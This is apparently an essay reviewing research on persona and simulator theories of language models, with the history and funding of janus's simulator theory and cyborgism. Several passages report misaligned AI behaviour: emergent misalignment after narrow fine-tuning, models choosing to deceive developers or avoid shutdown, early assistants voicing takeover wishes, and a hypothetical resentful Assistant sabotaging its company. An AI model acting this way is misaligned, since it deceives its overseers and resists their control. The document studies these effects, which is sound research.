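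Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona using a dictionary of features learned from pre-training text, because they expected the important representations to form during pre-training. Such a dictionary can represent a change only through features the model already had before post-training, so a new mechanism might appear as a confusing mixture of old features or be missed entirely. For cases where longer training has changed the model more, they suggest crosscoders, which can compare two versions of a model.

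Human judgment can add to the bias. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search that starts with the 200 features per subject whose activity rose most. The researchers then chose among these by hand, prioritizing those whose descriptions mentioned themes such as uncensored personas, deception or mockery. This is a sensible way to find personas, but it can't show how much of the change was unrelated to them.

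A model may also be able to represent a trait along several directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, the model learned the trait along other directions. The paper's own method removed the relevant directions completely, and the misalignment didn't return during a second pass through the data.

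### Rival explanations

Emergent misalignment might instead occur because narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. But Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Losing refusals can't explain that result, though it may contribute in other models.

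Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a more serious challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the misalignment spreads to prompts the model already represented as similar to the training data. They collected 822 prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

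The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by roughly half on average. A persona account doesn't easily explain this, since a person who gives dangerous medical advice is equally malicious in either format.

They also tested whether all misaligned models share a direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. A model that was only told to be evil did not tend to behave worse on prompts near the training data.

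These results are hard to reconcile with a single switch to an evil character. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged their scores in groups of up to 20. Distance also doesn't explain why a model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank rather than just giving more bad advice. The two accounts are compatible if training changes the Assistant's character, but mostly in contexts like those in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with fish and Python strings also suggest this.

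Other papers question whether the new character is coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the character should be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning might damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. As a test, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires as other characters. If the Assistant still becomes harmful, damage to the other characters can't be the whole explanation.

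Some findings have also proved fragile. Wang and colleagues made a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again with just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported very quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training replies. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They still replicated emergent misalignment, but their results show that the effect of a superficial property of the data can look like a change of character.

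### Changing what the model reads about AI

Researchers can also test where the Assistant comes from by changing the pre-training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

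The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which might involve deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the first group of questions but not the second. The base models, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose the bad action at these rates:

| Pre-training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
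|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and it carried over to the second group of questions. This fits nostalgebraist's idea that models fill in the Assistant's character from writing about AI. The filtered model is also evidence that public discussion of misaligned AI matters more than Hubinger expected, though the filter also removed fiction and ordinary writing about AI.

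After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout pre-training now also did better than the ordinary one, so reading bad examples does not always produce a worse assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading many such examples may make it easier for post-training to target bad behaviour. In some other versions, where the bad examples were added only near the end of pre-training, the harm lasted.

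The good documents also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. In the test, models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than the long tasks assistants now do.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training can widen a small difference between models. At the end of pre-training, its model scored only 2.8 points better than an ordinary one on a test of misaligned behaviour. The gap grew to 18.2 points after post-training that tied the Assistant to the intended character. The model seems to have learned the character during pre-training but rarely expressed it until post-training.

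### The model beneath the role

If a chat model were a neutral simulator, its own habits shouldn't affect the other characters it plays. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* by stopping 40 stories partway through and having six language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, play out the rest. Half were recent English short stories and half were unpublished Chinese drama scripts, so the models were unlikely to know the endings.

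Each character had a detailed profile with traits, relationships, memories and goals. At 3,846 points where a character made an important choice, the researchers ran the model again with only the character's name, location and factual memories. Another model rated how forceful each action was on a five-level scale, from yielding to wrongdoing such as threats or theft. It also judged which levels the profile called for. The main comparison used the 2,824 choices by characters whose answers in interviews during the story were consistent with their profiles.

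All six models made the stories flatter and less warm than the originals. The human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

The characters' interview scores averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, so they still remembered who they were. But in about three quarters of the choices, the model acted within the range the profile called for even without being given the profile. The profile demonstrably changed how forceful the action was in only 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. A character's interview score for traits didn't predict how much its profile affected its choices.

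The three-quarters figure partly reflects the coarse scale. Profiles called for the middle step, pressing on, more than half the time, and the judge could also accept a neighbouring step, so even a default unrelated to the character would often seem to fit. The profile's effect is clearer in choices where it called for crossing a line. The models did so 80% of the time with the profile and 66% without it.

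Zhang and colleagues conclude that the profile determines who a character is, but how far the character will go depends on the model. This supports Kulveit's view that the Assistant's traits persist under other roles and is consistent with the coin-flip experiment. However, the study didn't include base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the caution. Some of the endings may also have been unresolved because the simulation had no author steering the plot towards a conclusion.

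*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their chat versions on ordinary conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own output, while the chat versions were much worse at predicting human replies than their own. The best overall results came from having a base model write several possible replies and a chat model choose one without editing it, which is close to how a person works in Loom.

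## Who did the work, who paid for it and how the ideas reached the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of the main experiments on personas, but much of the thinking behind them came from forum posts by people outside the big laboratories. A writer using the pseudonym janus published the best known of these. Simulator theory is only partly the work of a lone outsider, though the pseudonym makes it look that way.

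### From private use to Conjecture

janus started exploring GPT-3 privately in the summer of 2020. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus recalls having no intention at first of getting useful work out of it. Discovering the model had made alignment janus's top priority, and the plan was to learn as much as possible about GPT-3 by playing with it. This "took no discipline", because janus had never had so much fun.

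When janus wrote the theory up two years later, an institution now supported the work, and a fair number of expert readers saw the essay before it reached the forum. In a note at the top of *Simulators*, janus reports doing the work while at Conjecture and thanks eight people, including Dupuis and Evan Hubinger, for comments on drafts.

Connor Leahy of Conjecture named cyborgism, and Dupuis and janus write that various people at the company helped develop its ideas, especially Leahy and Daniel Clothiaux. According to *the compleat cybornaut*, Conjecture also owned Bonsai, one of the main tools and the successor to janus's Loom, which was originally for AI Dungeon and its maker, Latitude. Outsiders who wanted to try the method had to use the old public version of Loom or one of the programs modeled on it.

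The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an annual survey of research projects in the field, lists the investors Plural Platform, Metaplanet and Firestreak Ventures among Conjecture's backers, along with EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker that supported the company in 2022. Both investors and a charity were therefore supporting Conjecture around the time janus wrote the essay there. The survey gives no amounts and does not show how much of the money went to janus's work.

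Conjecture later changed direction. By 2024 the survey described the company's main project as "cognitive software", which means building AI out of programs whose steps people can follow and which partly imitate human reasoning. The survey lists this among ways to avoid deep learning. Cyborgism takes nearly the opposite approach, since it uses a large, opaque network as it is and relies on a person to steer it.

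### Camps, training programmes and small groups

In 2023 the work moved to AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS. *the compleat cybornaut* describes simulator theory and cyborgism at the start of that year as "mostly theoretical speculations", though informed by a lot of practical use. The camp team wanted to give these ideas a firmer basis by working with models, recording what happened, and building tools and datasets for others. They hoped, for example, to build a library of prompts for subjects such as philosophy and alignment, so that experts wouldn't have to spend hours before getting anything useful from a base model.

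By then janus was no longer the main author. The forum's *Cyborgism* series has six posts by seven people, and janus is credited only on the first. Dupuis and the pseudonymous writer ukc10014 are each credited on four.

Dupuis used the description "Independent AI safety researcher" on the forum for a time. According to a later profile, Dupuis co-founded Mosaic Labs with Sofia Vanhanen. Its product, Nexus, is a discussion platform meant to help groups reason better, drawing on research into digital democracy and collective deliberation. Like cyborgism, Nexus is meant to use AI to help people think without handing the thinking over to it, but it focuses on many people talking to one another rather than one person steering a base model.

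janus's later interests were closer to those of the laboratories. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names janus in two fields. One is character training, alongside Amanda Askell and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The other is "model psychopathology", the study of strange behaviour in language models, such as the failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B", for what it reveals about how they work.

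### Who paid

Funding for cyborgism is much harder to trace after it left Conjecture. Three funders publish records of grants to small AI safety projects: the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; and Manifund, a website where donors choose among proposals. No known award in their records was made specifically for cyborgism.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report lists $316,000 for SERI MATS, which at that time paired promising researchers with mentors for eight weeks. The fund awarded the grant in June 2022, eight months before Dupuis and janus published their proposal. Cyborgism only later became one of the programme's many subjects, so it would be wrong to count the grant, or any particular share of it, as funding for cyborgism.

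The Long-Term Future Fund lets people ask it not to report their grants publicly, so a missing record is only weak evidence that nobody in the cyborgism group received a grant. In one of the fund's reports, 52 grantees had asked for this, and their grants totaled $1.41 million. The average was about $27,000, roughly what one person working alone might request for a few months of living costs.

The annual surveys give little information about staffing or funding. The 2023 edition estimated that about six people were working full-time on cyborgism, with a question mark after the number, and had only question marks for the funder and the amount. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave no staff estimate. It listed one output for the year, the Pantheon interface, and no publicly announced funding.

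The 2024 survey records small grants to other projects, such as $55,000 for a highly theoretical plan and $74,000 for a project that applies the mathematics of prediction to the internals of language models. So it would probably have included a large public grant to cyborgism if there had been one. But its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry and used only public information.

The 2025 edition no longer gives cyborgism its own entry and lists it, with simulators, as a cross-reference under character training. Arb Research warns that its survey focuses on papers and blog posts and omits most of what people share in chat groups, private documents and tweets. This matters more for cyborgism than for most agendas, because Dupuis and janus invited readers to join a Discord server and considered keeping parts of their work secret. The survey may therefore have missed some activity,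 though it also missed such activity in other fields that kept their entries.

Funding is easier to trace for the later research. For 2025, Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people worked full-time on emergent misalignment, with over $1 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, and lists 17 outputs. It names Anthropic and Coefficient Giving as funders of character training. Work on how stories about AI shape the models trained on them, including the study by Tice and colleagues, involved fewer people, 1 to 10, and Arb Research calls its funding unclear.

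### How the idea reached the laboratories

Some of the influence probably came through personal contact. Hubinger and Johannes Treutlein commented on drafts of janus's essay. Five months after it appeared, they and their co-authors published *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which discusses the prediction orthogonality thesis by name and largely accepts it. By 2025, Arb Research listed Hubinger, Treutlein and their co-author Adam Jermyn among Anthropic's safety researchers. It listed Leo Gao, who also read janus's drafts, under OpenAI.

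This shows that people who later worked at two major laboratories knew the argument early and in detail, but not that they persuaded their colleagues. Hubinger's own team preferred to write about "predictors", and much of their paper is about what could go wrong if a model is less of a pure predictor than janus assumed.

The idea reached a wider scientific audience in November 2023, when *Nature* published the paper on role-play by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. The paper uses janus's terms "simulator" and "simulacra" and cites the essay. It also builds on McDonell and Reynolds's own writing from 2021 about language models as "multiverse generators".

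Anthropic's 2026 post on the persona selection model gives the clearest acknowledgement of earlier work. Marks and colleagues write that they "claim no originality" for the ideas and cite six earlier works, in date order by janus, Jacob Andreas, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Steven Byrnes, and nostalgebraist. Four of the six have a single author, and two of those authors write under pseudonyms. Marks and colleagues see their contribution as stating the idea carefully, naming it, collecting the evidence and working out the consequences for AI development.

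We can't tell from a list of citations who learned what from whom. Marks and colleagues say that they had found the model useful "over the past few years", so they may have read janus in 2022 or arrived at the model through their own work. Their operating system view is very close to janus's essay, and both include the same comparison with the laws of physics. But their general terms for characters are "persona" and "agent model", and "agent model" comes from Andreas.

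### Who else had the idea

Other people had reached parts of the theory by the end of 2022, some of them before janus. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or possibly an engine that could drive many agents. This passage, which janus quotes, distinguished the model from its characters two years before *Simulators*.

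The word "simulacra" was also in use before janus's essay. Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Social Simulacra* about a month earlier, in August 2022. They used GPT-3 to fill a planned online community with invented members and posts, so that its designer could see how people might behave there before anyone joined. This made practical use of a model's ability to simulate many people at once. But they were solving a design problem, and they didn't discuss whether GPT-3 was an agent or what that would mean for safety.

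Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, came closer to the theory itself in *Language Models as Agent Models*, which appeared in December 2022. Andreas argued that a model predicting the next word can infer what the writer of a text is like, including their beliefs and goals, and use this to continue the text. The example of the expert and the joker on a bread forum works the same way. The paper came out three months after *Simulators*, but Andreas probably developed the argument independently, because it was a conference paper and conferences usually take months to review a submission.

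Anthropic was also using the idea before anyone there could have read janus's essay. The fourteen sample conversations that turned a base model into an early assistant date from 2021, and whoever wrote them would already have understood that the Assistant was a character.

The laboratories would probably have come to think of the Assistant as one persona among many even if janus had never written anything. But janus added a safety argument that Chalmers, Park and Andreas had not provided. janus compared GPT-3 with each of Bostrom's types, explained why pre-training gives a model no reward for gaining influence, and stated the prediction orthogonality thesis. janus also made the distinction between the model and its characters much easier to discuss by calling them "simulator" and "simulacra". These contributions are substantial, but narrower than discovering that language models play characters.

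### What Anthropic does with the idea

The most prominent practical use of these ideas is in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. If post-training selects a persona from those the model learned in pre-training, the Assistant's character depends on which personas are available. Once a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, it will draw on the AIs in its training data, and many of these are bad examples, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes generate statements about wanting to take over the world to make paperclips.

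Good human characters aren't a complete solution either, because an assistant's situation is so different from a person's. Marks and colleagues would like Claude to be comfortable with Anthropic switching it off or modifying it, and with having no lasting memory. They would also like it to be uncertain about its own nature and able to coordinate with many copies of itself. Few characters in novels have these traits. A model that bases the Assistant on an ordinary decent person may also give it an ordinary person's fear of death.

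Their remedy is for developers to add the missing character to the training text by writing stories and other documents in which an AI behaves admirably. These can be included in pre-training or in a separate stage between pre-training and post-training. Anthropic has done the latter. Marks and colleagues say that the constitution can be seen as an attempt to create such a character, which post-training then draws out. On this reading, the constitution helps to form Claude's character as well as giving engineers a specification to check its behaviour against.

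The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives this approach some support. Marks and colleagues slightly oversimplify the result when they cite it as showing that descriptions of bad AI lead to a worse assistant and descriptions of good AI to a better one. After post-training, the model whose pre-training included bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one.

It is also unclear how much the theory influenced the constitution. Marks and colleagues say only that the work "can be viewed through this lens". A company that had never heard of simulators might still write down the values it wanted its assistant to have and train the assistant on them.

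The persona account leads to less obvious advice about emotions. Claude and other assistants sometimes express distress or joy without any known training to do so. A developer could train an assistant to say that it has no feelings. But if the model has learned to represent the Assistant as much like a person, this training may teach it to play someone who hides their feelings and, more generally, conceals things. Developers could also train for whatever emotional style users like best, interfere as little as possible, or have the assistant say that the question is unsettled and that it was trained to give that answer. Marks and colleagues don't know which option is best. They note that even minimal interference wouldn't make the emotions authentic, since the assistant would probably be copying the way people and earlier chatbots write.

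Marks and colleagues also argue that, whether or not an AI can suffer, a model may represent the Assistant as believing it deserves decent treatment. If the Assistant also seems to have been forced into menial work, the model may play a resentful worker who sabotages the company. They therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, and add that developers might have to give up some uses of AI that no plausible character would accept.

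The account is also relevant to how Anthropic checks its models before release. Its researchers choose traits in advance, such as deception or awareness of being in a test, and look for signs of them in the model's internal activity. This is more likely to work if a deceptive Assistant uses the same internal representations as the deceptive people in the training text. If reinforcement learning creates a kind of deception unlike any that people have written about, these checks might miss it.

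In cyborgism, a person provides the goals, but Anthropic uses simulator theory to give an increasingly autonomous assistant a better character. The theory therefore reached the laboratories mainly as a guide to building more autonomous assistants, which cyborgism was meant to do without.

### What independence gave and what it cost

The main advantage of working alone was that janus could spend two years exploring one model before publishing the theory, without having to produce results on a schedule. The essay also has features that an academic journal would be unlikely to accept, including passages written by GPT-3. janus had given the model an early outline, partly to avoid writing the essay by hand, and kept some of the output in the final version, in a different style so that readers could recognise it.

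Freedom from publishing also made it easier to ask a question as general as what a language model would be like at the limit. janus complained that *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, a 2016 paper from Google Brain, never discussed this. The paper justified better models by pointing to improvements in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. The earliest serious discussion janus knew of was a few paragraphs posted in 2019 by a pseudonymous forum user, Gurkenglas.

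But being independent wasn't enough. Years earlier, janus had played with much smaller text-generating networks and enjoyed their garbled imitations of Shakespeare, but never asked what would happen if they kept improving, which janus calls a "huge mistake". janus's view changed only with GPT-3, which a well-funded company had built.

Much of the theory was never published. janus introduced *Simulators* as the first post in a series but warned that the rest might not follow. A commenter on *the compleat cybornaut*, evidently janus, mentions several "sadly still unpublished posts", some of which develop an analogy between a language model and a solver that fills in a text subject to probabilistic constraints. The commenter says that this view is compatible with the predictor and simulator views, and that anyone who understands one of the three deeply enough will arrive at the others. A full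 version of that argument might have shortened the long dispute over whether "simulator" is the right word, and an employer or a journal might have pressed janus to finish it.

The lack of experiments had more to do with access. To find the toxic persona feature, OpenAI's researchers needed GPT-4o's internal activity, which outsiders can't see. Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch. People with only a text interface could collect striking examples, but they couldn't look inside the model or change its training data. They also couldn't check how a company had trained it, which led janus to wrongly blame RLHF for mode collapse.

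Even access through the text interface depended on the companies. In 2020 anyone could use GPT-3 through a text-adventure game. By 2023 OpenAI was offering the base version of GPT-4 only to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the effects of AI. A reader of *the compleat cybornaut* encouraged others to apply, but wanted to know whether OpenAI was actually granting access, and whether it allowed computation-heavy tools like Loom and let people share what they found.
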